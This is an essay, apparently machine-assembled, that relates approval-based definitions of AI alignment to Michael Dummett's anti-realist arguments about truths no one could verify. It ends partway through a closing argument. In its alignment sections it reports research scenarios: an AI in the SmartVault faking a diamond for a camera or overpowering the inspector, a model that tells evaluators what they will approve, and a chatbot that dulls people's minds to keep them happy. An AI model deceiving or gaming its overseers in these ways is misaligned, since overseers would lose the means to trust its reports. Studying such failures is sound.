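# Truths no one could verify and the definition of AI alignment by approval

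## Approval as a definition of alignment, and the claims it cannot reach

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users want. Researchers disagree about what makes a system, or one of its outputs, aligned. One view, approval-defined alignment, is that an AI output is aligned if and only if a specified evaluator would approve it under specified conditions. The evaluator can be a person, a group or a procedure. The conditions usually include more time, information or help than anyone has in practice.

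Approval works well enough for much of what an AI produces, because an evaluator can run code or look up a date. But some claims seem impossible for any evaluator to verify, however patient or well informed. Philosophers had argued about such claims for decades before AI alignment became a concern. The best-known doubter is Michael Dummett (1925–2011), a British philosopher who questioned whether a statement can be true if nobody could ever recognise its truth. His reason was that speakers could never show that they understood such a statement. Dummett did not write about approval as a test for AI, and the researchers who developed the approval idea did not build on his work, so the arguments that join the two are reconstructions.

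### Approval-directed agents

The approval idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who described "approval-directed" agents in December 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Arthur estimates the number Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1.

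Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about the best outcome. An approval-directed agent has an obvious disadvantage. In chess, it makes moves that look good to Hugh, and these may be worse than the best moves available. Christiano thought this disadvantage worth accepting, because a small error in describing Hugh's approval seemed likely to produce a lacklustre agent, while a small error in specifying a goal could produce one that works against its users.

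*Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's follow-up essay on Arbital, describes an agent that picks the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider a to be good "upon reflection". According to the essay, the operator has to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Long enough reflection would reveal which. But to reward the right choice, the operator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think. The operator therefore approves of the choice that the evidence favours, even if the diamond turns out to be in the other box.

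Christiano proposed approval-direction as a way for an agent to choose actions, not as a definition of "aligned". In 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes the operator likes them still counts as aligned. An approval-directed agent only needs to rank its options, and if one answer is hard to rate, it can give another, such as "nobody knows". But a definition of alignment has to classify every output an AI might produce, including those a sensible agent would avoid.

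More recent work uses approval without defining alignment by it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made it part of a training reward. Their agent optimises only its next step, and the reward for that step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent then has no incentive to learn long plans whose only benefits are ones the overseer did not foresee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, comes closer to a definition. It says that it would be enough to rule out misalignment if people knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and "always correctly endorsed those outputs". The word "correctly" presupposes a standard for judging endorsements, which a definition by approval alone lacks unless its description of the evaluator supplies one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026)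 has a similar presupposition when it describes human feedback, preference data and written principles as imperfect proxies. A proxy stands in for something else, but the approval definition equates alignment with the approval of a properly specified evaluator.

### Hidden from whom?

Whether a fact can be verified depends on who is checking. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a building called the SmartVault, where an AI uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Humans judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they like. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake that looks just as good on camera.

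Here the truth is hidden from the evaluator, meaning that this evaluator cannot establish it but some other possible inquirer could, for example by walking into the vault and testing the stone. Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable enough AI would incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself, but that is a practical obstacle. They describe facts of this sort as "objective properties of the outside world", which is hard to dispute. If the evaluator approves and the diamond is gone, the approval was a mistake. They are concerned that an AI trained on human verdicts may become an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would judge true, whatever the AI itself believes.

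Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the dependence on the observer explicit. They call a variable latent for an agent when the agent has no direct access to it at the moment of decision. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope, without any change in the planet itself. A variable can also be latent for only one of two agents who have the same data. In another of their examples, a drone and its human operator receive the same laser scans of the surroundings, but only the drone can make out the shapes of the objects in them.

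A fact may also be hidden from all humans, temporarily or permanently, even though a more capable inquirer could establish it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and understood its strength only after the game. This is a mild case because they did come to understand it, but there could be strategies whose merits no human would ever grasp. For those, a human evaluator's approval would be worth little. But the evaluator need not be human. If the definition names a sufficiently capable AI, or a human helped by one, that evaluator could establish the fact.

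A fact hidden from everyone, if any exists, is one that no possible inquirer could establish. Suppose a hospital patient dies at night with nobody in the room and no monitor attached. Over the years, every trace that could bear on her last minutes disappears, including the body, the chart and the state of the room. Her family then asks an AI system whether she suffered, and it replies, "She felt no pain." The family wants an accurate answer, so comfort alone does not count in the reply's favour. A more intelligent evaluator would have no more evidence than a less intelligent one, and thinking for longer would not help either of them.

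One could object that if the patient was in pain, she was presumably aware of it. But if she was unconscious, she felt no pain and nobody noticed this, including her. One could also object that a nurse might have come in, or that somebody might have attached a monitor. Whether someone who could have been present but was not counts as a possible inquirer is disputed. *Anti-realist Semantics*, a paper on Dummett's position, allows that the exact boundary of "possible awareness" might be controversial. On the most generous reading, any observer who might have stood at the bedside counts, and the patient's case is no longer hidden from everyone. The example is strongest if possible inquirers have to start from the evidence that is left.

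### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano drew a related line between accessible and inaccessible information, this time from the standpoint of someone who trains an AI. Information is accessible if the trainer can check it directly, given other accessible information. It is also accessible if a model can supply it by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that gives the right answers in checkable cases also gives the right answers in others. For instance, a model that has learned to predict the next day might go on to predict the next month correctly. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two rules, and everything else is inaccessible.

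Christiano's leading example of inaccessible information is "What is Alice thinking?" Anyone can check a prediction of what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak. A model that predicts her words well probably contains some representation of her thoughts, but nobody can check a report of those thoughts against the thoughts themselves, and there is little reason to expect the model to produce an accurate report. Similarly, a person's bank statement is accessible, but the amount of money they really have may not be.

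Information can be inaccessible in this sense even when someone has it, as Alice knows a good deal about what she is thinking. Christiano acknowledged that accessibility is a matter of degree, and better tools can make more information accessible. His distinction leaves open whether an inaccessible question always has an answer. A reader who replied to the essay distinguished information that is merely hard to obtain from questions that have no unique answer, and suggested that "What is Alice thinking?" may be one of the latter. If so, lack of access is only part of the trainer's difficulty with Alice.

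Neither direct checking nor transfer can establish whether the patient felt pain. A model could learn from monitored patients how illness, medication and brain activity correlate with reports of pain, but applying it to this patient would require data about her, and the only surviving fact is that she died. The model could only estimate how often patients in general suffer at the end of life. That estimate could support "she probably felt no pain" or its opposite, but not the AI's unqualified statement.

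### Verifiers with two values

Researchers who give alignment a formal definition often assume that every case has a status. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, define an alignment verifier as a function

R_a: S* → {0, 1}

where S* is the set of sequences of states of the environment. R_a assigns 1 to a sequence that is aligned with human interests and 0 to one that is not. A function of this kind has a value for every member of its domain, and here the only values are 0 and 1. Take two histories that differ in whether the patient suffered and match in every trace that survives her. The verifier may give them the same value or different ones, but it gives each of them a value. There is no room for an unsettled case.

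Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to separate harm that a learning system causes by changing the world as it optimises from the ordinary side effects of technology. Two values were enough for that, so it would be unfair to read their use of two values as a considered position on truth. Human approval enters only with a further premise, the "Human Validator Assumption", that a person who observes a sequence in a simulator can determine whether it is aligned. With this premise, they prove that if a human examines at least log(1/ν)/δ randomly sampled sequences and finds all of them aligned, then with probability at least 1 − ν no more than a fraction δ of the system's sequences are misaligned. For δ = 1% and ν = 5%, about 300 samples are enough.

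They also explain how the premise can fail. A chatbot that learns to make people happy might do so by slowly lowering their intelligence, and a human who watched the simulation would see only happy people. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film. More samples do not help, because the observer makes the same mistake each time. One could add a measure of intelligence to the chatbot simulation, but nothing comparable is available for the patient.

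Several results in computer science concern alignment that nobody can verify, which is different from alignment that is unsettled. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a judge function that returns True or False for each output of an AI, given its input. It shows that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether all its outputs would pass. The result, published again in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), applies Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. It assumes that each output has a verdict, so whether all of an AI's outputs would pass has a definite answer, but no single method gets that answer right for every AI.

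Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes cases in which an AI is "genuinely safe" although a given formal system cannot prove it. This treats safety as a fact that does not depend on proof in that system. A stronger system might still prove it, so the fact need not be one that no one could verify. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a notion of verifiability that is "strictly epistemic", that is, about evidence. A hypothesis about a model's alignment is verifiable under a testing regime when no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observable results. On this definition, two models could match on every test even though only one was aligned.

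### Bivalence, excluded middle and gaps

The assumption behind these formal treatments resembles bivalence, the principle in logic that every meaningful statement is either true or false. Bivalence implies that the statement "she felt no pain", said of the patient, is already either true or false, even if nobody can ever find out which. Someone who says "we will never know" has not denied this.

Excluded middle is the logical law "p or not p". In the patient's case it gives "either she felt no pain or she felt some". It is easy to confuse with bivalence, but it does not mention truth, and some philosophers accept one without the other. A case from Christiano and colleagues shows how this could make sense. A thief replaces the atoms of the diamond one at a time over many years. Halfway through, it still sounds right to say that the stone on the pedestal either is or is not the original diamond.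 Yet it is at least plausible that "this is the original diamond" is then neither true nor false. A statement that is neither true nor false has a truth-value gap.

Christiano and colleagues set such border cases aside, but the patient's case is not one of them. Someone who had tracked every atom of the diamond would still not know what to say, because "the original diamond" is vague. "Pain" is vague at the edges too, but suppose the patient was either in agony or deeply unconscious, so that vagueness is not an issue. If "she felt no pain" is then neither true nor false, that must be because no evidence is possible, which is a much more contentious reason than vagueness. Doubting bivalence for this reason is a form of anti-realism about meaning. It is distinct from anti-realism about morality, since an anti-realist about meaning can still believe that deceiving the family would be objectively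 wrong.

Read literally, the approval definition does classify the AI's reply as aligned or not, but the result depends on the evaluator's habits. An evaluator who approves only what the evidence supports would approve neither "she felt no pain" nor "she felt pain", so neither reply would be aligned, even if one of them is true. A more lenient evaluator who gives comforting answers the benefit of the doubt would approve the AI's reply, which would then be aligned even if she died in agony. In the SmartVault, we can remove this kind of arbitrariness by specifying a better-informed evaluator, one who has tested the stone, but for the patient there is no better-informed evaluator to specify. This leaves open whether the claim that she felt no pain has an alignment status at all and, if it does, what determines it.

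## Dummett's argument against truth beyond verification

Whether "she felt no pain" has an alignment status may depend on whether it is either true or false. Most people assume it must be, but Dummett thought this assumption needs a defence that our understanding of the statement does not provide.

The assumption belongs to semantic realism, the view that statements can be true or false whether or not anyone could find out. Semantic anti-realists hold that a statement can be true only if there is some possible way of recognising that it is true. They still regard statements about the patient's last minutes as meaningful. Slade's thesis in defence of Dummett, *Anti-Realism* (1982), contrasted this view with logical positivism, which required every meaningful assertion to be verifiable or falsifiable. Dummett's anti-realist accepts that we understand many statements we have no guaranteed way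 of checking, and asks what this understanding consists in.

Dummett worked on the argument for more than thirty years. "Truth" (1959) contains its best-known example, a man called Jones who never faced danger. "Realism", written in 1963 and published in 1978, recasts disputes about what is real as disputes about kinds of statement. "The Reality of the Past" (1969) discusses statements about history, and "What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976) develops the account of understanding that the argument depends on. *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), based on lectures Dummett gave at Harvard in 1976, combines these ideas.

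Dummett took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use, so that knowing what a word means is being able to use it correctly. He took a model of what giving up realism involves from the intuitionists, a school of mathematicians founded by L. E. J. Brouwer. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, and that its negation is true only if we can prove that no proof of the statement is possible. They therefore reject some arguments that other mathematicians accept. If R follows from P and also from not-P, classical logic allows a mathematician to assert R at once, by excluded middle, but an intuitionist first has to prove P or prove not-P. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett was not convinced by Brouwer's own case for this logic, which relied on constructions in each mathematician's private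 mind, and looked for a case based on public language instead.

### Undecidable statements

Dummett called a sentence undecidable if we have no effective means, even in principle, of deciding whether it is true or false. He thought that a few features of language produce most of these sentences. Among them are our ability to talk about places and times we cannot reach, above all the remote past, and our ability to generalise over infinite totalities, such as all future time. For example, a single settler would refute "nobody will ever live on this island again", but if time has no end, we could never confirm it by waiting.

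Counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would have happened if things had been different, are another source. They are more common than they look, because we explain many properties by a test. For example, we call a sample soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it in water. Philosophers usually include other people's minds as a source too. The patient's case combines two of these sources, since it concerns a past event in someone else's mind.

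### The argument in steps

Dummett never set the argument out as a numbered list. Put together from his writings, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who understands a statement knows something, and this knowledge must be able to show itself in how they use the statement.
2. According to semantic realism, what they know is the statement's truth condition, that is, what has to be the case for it to be true.
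3. Sometimes this knowledge is explicit, because the speaker can state the condition in other words. But the speaker must also understand those other words, so the knowledge cannot be explicit in every case.
4. Where it is not explicit, it has to consist in an ability. The obvious candidate is the ability to recognise that the condition obtains whenever it does.
5. With an undecidable statement, nobody has this ability. Recognising the condition in favourable cases is not enough, because the realist holds that the same condition can also obtain where nobody could recognise it.
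6. So nothing that speakers do can fully show that they know the truth condition as the realist conceives it.
7. Speakers do understand undecidable statements. Their understanding must therefore consist in something that their use can show, such as knowing what would count as establishing the statement.
8. We then have to explain truth by way of what would establish a statement, and this gives us no ground for assuming that every statement is either true or false.

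This is the manifestation argument. A nurse who says of a patient, "She is in pain", shows that she understands the sentence by looking at the patient's face, fetching morphine, and withdrawing the remark if the patient turns out to be laughing. When asked about the woman who died unobserved, the nurse says she does not know. That answer also shows understanding, but a colleague who doubted there was any hidden fact would give the same one. Nothing in how the nurse responds to evidence, or to its absence, seems to show that she grasps a kind of truth that no evidence could reach. Dummett called this supposed grasp "a piece of mythology", put together like a centaur from parts of real things. It was meant to work like explicit knowledge, except that nobody could state it.

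Wittgenstein had imagined a similar case, in which a realist and an idealist teach their children to talk about physical objects. The children end up using the words in the same way, except that the realist's children learn to say that objects exist unperceived and the idealist's learn to deny it. Wittgenstein suspected that the two differed only in their battle cry. Dummett thought that the realist and the anti-realist also differ in practice, because they accept different arguments as valid, as the intuitionists had shown in mathematics.

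The acquisition argument concerns how anyone could have learnt such a truth condition. A child learns "in pain" from cases in which adults can tell whether someone is in pain, and adults correct the child by pointing to tears, bruises and complaints. They cannot use a case of pain that nothing could reveal. If the child learns only from recognisable cases, it is hard to see how the child could acquire the idea of a condition that might hold even though no one could recognise that it did.

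Taken alone, the acquisition argument is the weaker of the two. A realist can reply that the child extrapolates, since people regularly learn more than their teachers show them. That reply raises the question of what the child has when the extrapolation succeeds, which is the question behind the manifestation argument. Slade therefore ranked manifestation before acquisition. Gardiner (1994), in *Dummett and Putnam*, agreed that the acquisition argument succeeds if and only if the manifestation argument does, although he was defending realism and Slade was attacking it.

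### Was Jones brave?

In "Truth", Dummett asks whether Jones, a man now dead who never encountered danger, was brave. To call a man brave is to say something about how he acts in danger. "Jones was brave" therefore amounts to "if Jones had faced danger, he would have acted bravely", and "Jones was not brave" to "if Jones had faced danger, he would not have acted bravely".

A conditional like this needs something to make it true. An undropped glass would have broken if someone had dropped it, and the structure of the glass makes this true. Dummett agreed with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that such conditionals cannot be "barely true", meaning true without resting on any other kind of fact. If nothing Jones did, and nothing else about him, favours either conditional, there is no reason to assume that one of them must be true.

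If Jones had been in danger, he would surely have either acted bravely or failed to, but it does not follow that there is a fact about which he would have done. Similarly, if someone had tossed a coin that in fact stayed in a pocket, it would have landed heads or tails, but there may be no fact about which.

A realist can answer that brave conduct is only evidence of bravery, which is a trait of character that Jones had or lacked all along. Dummett replied in 1959 that we learnt the word "brave" by reference to conduct, and that a statement made true by a different kind of fact would not be the one we learnt. But in 1991 he accepted that someone who identifies mental states with brain states is likely to keep bivalence, since such a person will presumably hold that a given brain event either took place or did not. The example works best for people who already think that bravery consists only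 in how someone acts or would act.

Pain also differs from bravery because it is an occurrence, not a tendency to act in some way. Another of Dummett's cases is closer to the patient's. A writer reports that the ending of a short story suddenly came to him, but the telephone rang and he lost it. At the time he smiled and perhaps muttered "That's it". Half of his inspirations turn out to be good, and the other half are confusion that feels like insight. He behaves the same way in both cases, so if only his behaviour could make it true that the lost ending was good, there may be no fact about whether it was. Few people would say the same of pain, because they take pain to be more than behaviour. The example of Jones therefore does not carry over to the patient by itself, and Dummett needs the general argument about understanding.

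### Why nobody can point to a gap

An anti-realist who follows the intuitionists cannot conclude that "Jones was brave" and "she was in pain" are neither true nor false, though that conclusion would be natural. Let p be "she was in pain", and assume that "p" is true exactly when p, and likewise for "not-p". If there were a truth-value gap, neither "p" nor "not-p" would be true. It would follow that not-p and also that not-not-p, which is a contradiction.

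- "p" is not true. If p were the case, "p" would be true. So not-p.
- "not-p" is not true. If not-p were the case, "not-p" would be true. So not-not-p.
- Not-p and not-not-p contradict each other.

Intuitionistic logic permits each of the first two steps, because each rejects a supposition that leads to a contradiction. Neither step uses excluded middle or cancels a double negation. The supposition that the statement falls into a gap is therefore contradictory even without classical logic.

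This does not bring bivalence back. The proof shows that "p" and "not-p" cannot both fail to be true. In classical logic it would follow that one of them is true. In intuitionistic logic it does not, because the proof establishes only "not-not-(p or not-p)", and intuitionists do not allow the double negation to be removed. The anti-realist therefore declines to assert that "she was in pain" is true or false, but also denies that it is neither. Dummett acknowledged in 1991 that, on the kind of theory he favoured, it would be impossible to identify any statement as neither true nor false.

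Writers on the subject, including Dummett, have not always kept to this. Slade describes some statements about the past as meaningful "but neither true nor false". In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett compares reality to a novel, which has gaps because it leaves some questions about its characters unanswered. One can read the comparison as a refusal to assume that every question has an answer, which is consistent with the proof. His later wording is harder to defend. Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* quotes him as writing in 2005 that if nothing would justify either asserting or denying a statement, it will not be true or false, "although we shall not be able to know that this is so". But supposing that there is a gap produces the contradiction, even if we cannot tell where the gap is.

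Anyone who wants gaps has to give up one of the assumptions about truth, and one version of anti-realism that Dummett described in "The Reality of the Past" does so. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, a set of notes for students, gives the example of the two princes who died in the Tower of London. In the example, the surviving evidence leaves two possible histories, one in which Richard III killed them and one in which Henry, Earl of Richmond, did. A statement is absolutely true if it is true in every history that fits the evidence. "Richard killed them" is then neither absolutely true nor absolutely false, but "Either Richard killed them or he did not" is absolutely true, since it holds in each history. There is no contradiction, because even if Richard killed them, it would not follow that "Richard killed them" is absolutely true. The drawback is that this notion of truth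 is close to certainty, and a realist will say that Dummett's question was about something else.

The gap in ordinary truth that worried Dummett in 1959 differed from the kind other philosophers had proposed. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford colleague, had argued that a statement about something that does not exist, such as the present king of France, is neither true nor false. According to Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett’s ‘Truth’* (2017), Dummett rejected this because we aim at truth when we make statements, and a statement that refers to nothing misses that aim. He counted it as false. The difficulty about Jones's bravery arises even though Jones existed and everything else in the statement refers as it should.

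### Building hidden cases out of open ones

Realists have disputed several steps of the argument. One common reply is that we do not learn sentences one at a time. A speaker learns "in pain" from cases where pain is evident, and learns the past tense from other sentences, such as "it rained this morning". The speaker can then combine the two to understand what it would be for someone to have been in pain, and a lack of evidence in a particular case does not change what "he was in pain" means.

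Dummett accepted that we build sentences in this way, but he thought this only moves the problem. If every word in the sentence came from the part of language where we can check what we say, the sentence would be decidable too. A device such as the past tense, the counterfactual conditional or generalisation over an infinite totality makes it undecidable, so we need to know what it is for a speaker to understand that device. If speakers learn the past tense from memories, records and other traces, the realist still has to explain how they came to apply it to events that left no traces.

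The realist can also appeal to analogy. We can survey a small room, so we can imagine a being that surveys all of space and time. We know our own minds directly, so we can imagine a being that inspects other people's. We might then understand "she was in pain" as describing what such a being would find. Dummett accepted this as an account of why realism is attractive, but not as a justification for it.

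To explain why, he imagined a being who answers questions about arithmetic and claims to be able to complete infinitely many calculations in a finite time by working faster and faster. Wherever people could check, his answers have matched their own, except once, when the mistake turned out to be in an accepted human proof. Visitors ask him whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of prime numbers such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. If he existed and would answer any question, we could safely reason as though every arithmetical statement were true or false, because we could always ask him. But we would be entitled to do so because he was there to answer, so a merely imaginary arithmetician does not help, whether or not mathematicians settle the twin prime question themselves.

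This rests on the same point as Jones's case. If the being existed, it would answer either "true" or "false". It does not follow that there is a particular answer it would give, unless we already assume that the statement has a truth value. Imagining a perfect observer at the patient's bedside does not help the realist either. The observer would have seen either pain or no pain, but to say that there is a fact about which is to assume what the realist set out to show. Dummett, who was a Catholic, gave a parallel answer to the suggestion that God must know. God knows every true proposition, but we cannot infer from this how many true propositions there are.

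### Truth-value links

The patient might have said "I am in pain" at three in the morning. If that was true, then "she was in pain at three" is true today. A truth-value link is a connection like this between the truth of a statement at one time and the truth of a related statement at another. The realist can use it to explain how we come by the idea of a truth without evidence. We know what it is for a statement about the present to be true, and we know that traces can disappear. In an example from *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, Dummett is in his college room in 1969 and a bomb then destroys every sign of his movements. In 1970 it is still true that he was in his room the year before, because the link does not depend on whether evidence survives.

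The anti-realist can accept the link. Under it, if "she is in pain" was true at three, then "she was in pain at three" is true now. This does not imply that "she is in pain" was either true or false at three independently of what anyone could establish. An anti-realist about everything, including the present, does not grant that further claim. An anti-realist about the past alone grants it for the present, but only within each history that fits the evidence, and nothing now determines which history is the actual one. So the link lets us infer that the past-tense sentence is true now if the present-tense sentence was true at three, but it cannot show that the present-tense sentence was true.

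Still, the reply has force, because the anti-realist's position must change as evidence disappears. Suppose the patient was in agony and knew it. While she was alive there was evidence, if only her own awareness, and an anti-realist could agree that she was in pain. Once all traces have gone, an anti-realist is no longer entitled to assume that she was ever in pain. Dummett endorsed this view of the past only reluctantly in 1969. He later said that it would remove past events from reality as well as from our knowledge, and he tried to avoid that consequence in *Truth and the Past* (2004) and a 2005 article.

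Part of his new case came from Euler's proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg without crossing some bridge twice. Suppose an observer stands at each bridge, leaves as soon as a walker has crossed it and does not record the time. Together the observers can report that the walker crossed every bridge, so the walker must have crossed some bridge twice. But the observer at that bridge had left before the second crossing, and it is too late for anyone to observe it now. If valid arguments are to preserve truth, truth cannot be limited to what we can now verify. Dummett therefore proposed that a statement about an observable event is true if and only if a suitably placed observer would have observed it.

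Moretti argues that the past can still vanish even with this adjustment, although somebody at the bedside could have observed the patient's condition. Dummett insisted that a counterfactual about what an observer would have seen holds only if there is some ground for it. In Moretti's example, a man comes home to find his parrot dead and feathers in the cat's claws, which is good evidence that an observer would have seen the cat kill the bird. He cleans up, the cat cleans its claws, and eventually everybody forgets. There is then no ground left for saying what an observer would have seen, and Dummett can no longer count the killing as part of reality. The same happens to the patient's pain when her chart and body disappear. Moretti doubts that any further adjustment would help as long as the theory deals with inquirers of limited powers. Hilary Putnam and Crispin Wright idealised the conditions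 of inquiry instead, which changes the theory considerably.

This consequence is hard to accept. A person who is in pain now and expects all trace of it to disappear has no reason to think that the pain will then cease to have occurred. Someone convinced by the manifestation argument may accept the consequence anyway, but others can reasonably take it as evidence that one of the argument's premises is false.

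### Does ordinary use show enough?

Other replies concern the demand that understanding must show itself. One is that speakers may already meet it by reasoning classically. Most people would accept "either she was in pain or she was not" without asking about evidence, and they rely on such statements in argument. Dummett replied that people can reason on an assumption without having given it any content. If teachers had trained us from childhood to treat every counterfactual as true or false, we would feel sure that there was a definite answer to how our lives would have gone in another career. The training might explain that feeling, but it would not show that there was an answer.

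A realist might also treat knowledge of truth conditions as part of a scientific theory of language. Physicists accept particles they never observe directly, because a theory that includes them explains what they do observe. Similarly, we could attribute knowledge of truth conditions to speakers because the best overall theory of their language includes it, without matching each piece of knowledge to a piece of behaviour. Dummett thought this a strong debating position, but he objected that the theory must also explain what it is for one person to understand one sentence. People often know part of a language, and someone may misunderstand a sentence because of a single unfamiliar word. If we attribute knowledge to speakers without explaining what each piece of it consists in, we leave these cases unexplained.

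Strawson suggested, more simply, that speakers show their grasp of a truth condition by responding appropriately to evidence for and against it. Wright (1979) replied in *Strawson on Anti-Realism* that for some statements the evidence can at best be persuasive, never conclusive. He asked how sensitivity to circumstances we can recognise could amount to a complete grasp of a condition that may hold beyond them. In *Anti-realist Semantics* he asked why we should describe understanding these statements as knowing their truth conditions at all. Speakers do have a skill with evidence, but attributing to them a further conception that is supposed to produce this skill seems to add nothing.

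The philosopher John McDowell gave the realist a better answer. On his view, we sometimes see directly that another person is in pain, rather than inferring it from behaviour. We then observe the truth condition itself, and a speaker who says "she is in pain" shows a grasp of it. The same condition can also hold when nobody is there to see it. McDowell also thought that anyone who knows the language can hear in ordinary speech what a speaker means, so no further demonstration is necessary.

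This directly challenges step 5, which says that recognition in favourable cases is not enough. Dummett would reply that the nurse's success with living patients does not show whether she has grasped a condition that can hold beyond all evidence or one that cannot. He also required an explanation of understanding that does not presuppose mastery of a language. McDowell's description does presuppose it, since only someone who already understands English can hear what the nurse means. But it is not obvious that such an explanation is possible or that we need one. If we do not need one, the manifestation argument loses much of its force.

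Critics have often called the demand a form of behaviourism, because it seems to reduce understanding to observable performance. Dummett's talk of "observable linguistic and non-linguistic behaviour" gives this criticism some basis. But he also insisted that understanding is conscious, unlike the response of somebody acting on a post-hypnotic suggestion, and he warned against regarding mastery of a language as a purely practical ability.

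The demand can also rest on the connection between meaning and justification. Suppose two speakers agree about everything that would justify asserting "she was in pain", and about everything that would count against it. It is then hard to see how they could mean different things by the sentence. On this reading, Dummett was asking what a difference in meaning could consist in, rather than reducing meaning to behaviour or worrying chiefly about how we find out what others mean. This seems to me the better reading, but it does not settle the dispute, because a realist can say that the difference lies in what the speakers take to be possible beyond the evidence.

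### How undecidable is undecidable?

Even if the demand is fair, the argument needs the right kind of statement. *The challenge for realism*, a book chapter on Dummett, gives the argument's first premise as the claim that we understand sentences for which we lack a decision procedure. Lacking a procedure guaranteed to settle a question is a much weaker condition than having no possible way to settle it. *Decidability*, an appendix to the same book, notes that Dummett's use of the notion of decidability is controversial.

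In *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981), Wright showed that lacking a guaranteed way to decide a statement does not by itself establish verification-transcendent truth. Suppose someone accepts bivalence for such a statement. This person has to admit that we cannot guarantee that truth coincides with what we can discover. But it does not follow that there could be a truth that nobody can discover. That conclusion requires moving from "we cannot guarantee that P" to "it is possible that not-P", a step that intuitionists have reason to reject.

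As Dummett mentions, mathematicians proved only in 1882 that π is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Before then, they had no method that was sure to settle the question, but the truth was still within their reach.

Wright separated several ideas that Dummett tended to combine under the name of realism. Someone can accept bivalence for statements that we cannot be sure of deciding without accepting that verification-transcendent truth is possible, and vice versa. Two further claims are that understanding always consists in knowing truth conditions and that every true statement has something that makes it true. Wright treated the possibility of verification-transcendent truth as the central doctrine because Dummett's arguments bear on it most directly. He also described theories in which excluded middle holds although neither "p" nor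 "not-p" is true in the relevant sense, much as in the case of the princes. So an anti-realist might be able to keep classical logic, and Dummett's call to revise it needs more support than the manifestation argument provides.

An anti-realist has difficulty saying that the patient is a better example than an unsolved problem in mathematics, even though we know that all the evidence about the patient has gone. Gardiner argues that no anti-realist can consistently present a sentence as undecidable in the way that the manifestation argument requires. If truth is a matter of what someone could establish, then saying that nobody could ever establish p means that p is not true, and hence that not-p. Saying that nobody could ever establish not-p likewise means that not-not-p, which gives the same contradiction that ruled out gaps. The anti-realist can produce examples that are undecidable in the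 weaker sense, but they need not involve verification-transcendent truth. Examples in the stronger sense would involve it, but the anti-realist cannot assert that there are any.

Dummett's best defence is that he does not have to assert that "she was in pain" has a truth value that may be impossible to discover. The realist already believes this, and Dummett can ask the realist what grasping such a truth condition would amount to. The argument then challenges the realist's own description of the case. It may show that the realist has not justified assuming bivalence, but it does not provide an example of a statement without a truth value.

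It also remains unclear what "not" means for an anti-realist outside mathematics. Wright considered the natural extension of the intuitionists' account, on which we may assert not-p once our information justifies the claim that no investigation, however thorough, would justify asserting p. Oddly, this would let us assert that Jones was not brave simply because nobody can find out. Likewise, the AI could say that the patient was not in pain merely because the evidence has disappeared. Wright joked that on this account the four-minute warning of a nuclear attack might entitle us to deny almost everything still undecided. He saw little reason for an anti-realist to accept the account. The mathematical model does not transfer easily, because a proof settles a matter permanently, whereas new information can overturn the evidence for an ordinary statement. In 1981 he regarded the right account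 of negation as an open question.

In his last lecture as a professor at Oxford, in 1992, Dummett described his work as asking how far, and in what contexts, this line of argument could be taken. He could not believe that it failed for every subject, and he thought it almost as unlikely that it succeeded for all of them. The past troubled him most, and in his books and articles of the 2000s he was still trying to avoid the conclusion that facts about the past disappear when the evidence for them does.

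## The view that such claims have no settled alignment status

Dummett's argument is about whether a claim is true, whereas alignment is a property of what an AI does. Defining alignment by approval offers a way to connect the two. If an output is aligned only because a suitable evaluator would approve it, and no evaluator could have grounds for a verdict, perhaps no one is entitled to call the output aligned or misaligned. This is a reconstruction of what someone who accepted both Dummett's and Christiano's ideas might say about the patient, though neither of them drew this conclusion.

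### From approval to an unsettled status

The argument relies on warrant, which is evidence or proof good enough to justify asserting a statement. It applies to the reply "She felt no pain" as follows.

1. An output is aligned or misaligned only because of the verdict that the specified evaluator would give on it.
2. When the output is a factual claim, the evaluator approves it exactly when there is warrant for the claim, and disapproves of it exactly when there is warrant for the claim's denial.
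3. Nothing could warrant the claim that the patient felt no pain, and nothing could warrant its denial.
4. So no one may say that the reply is aligned, and no one may say that it is misaligned.

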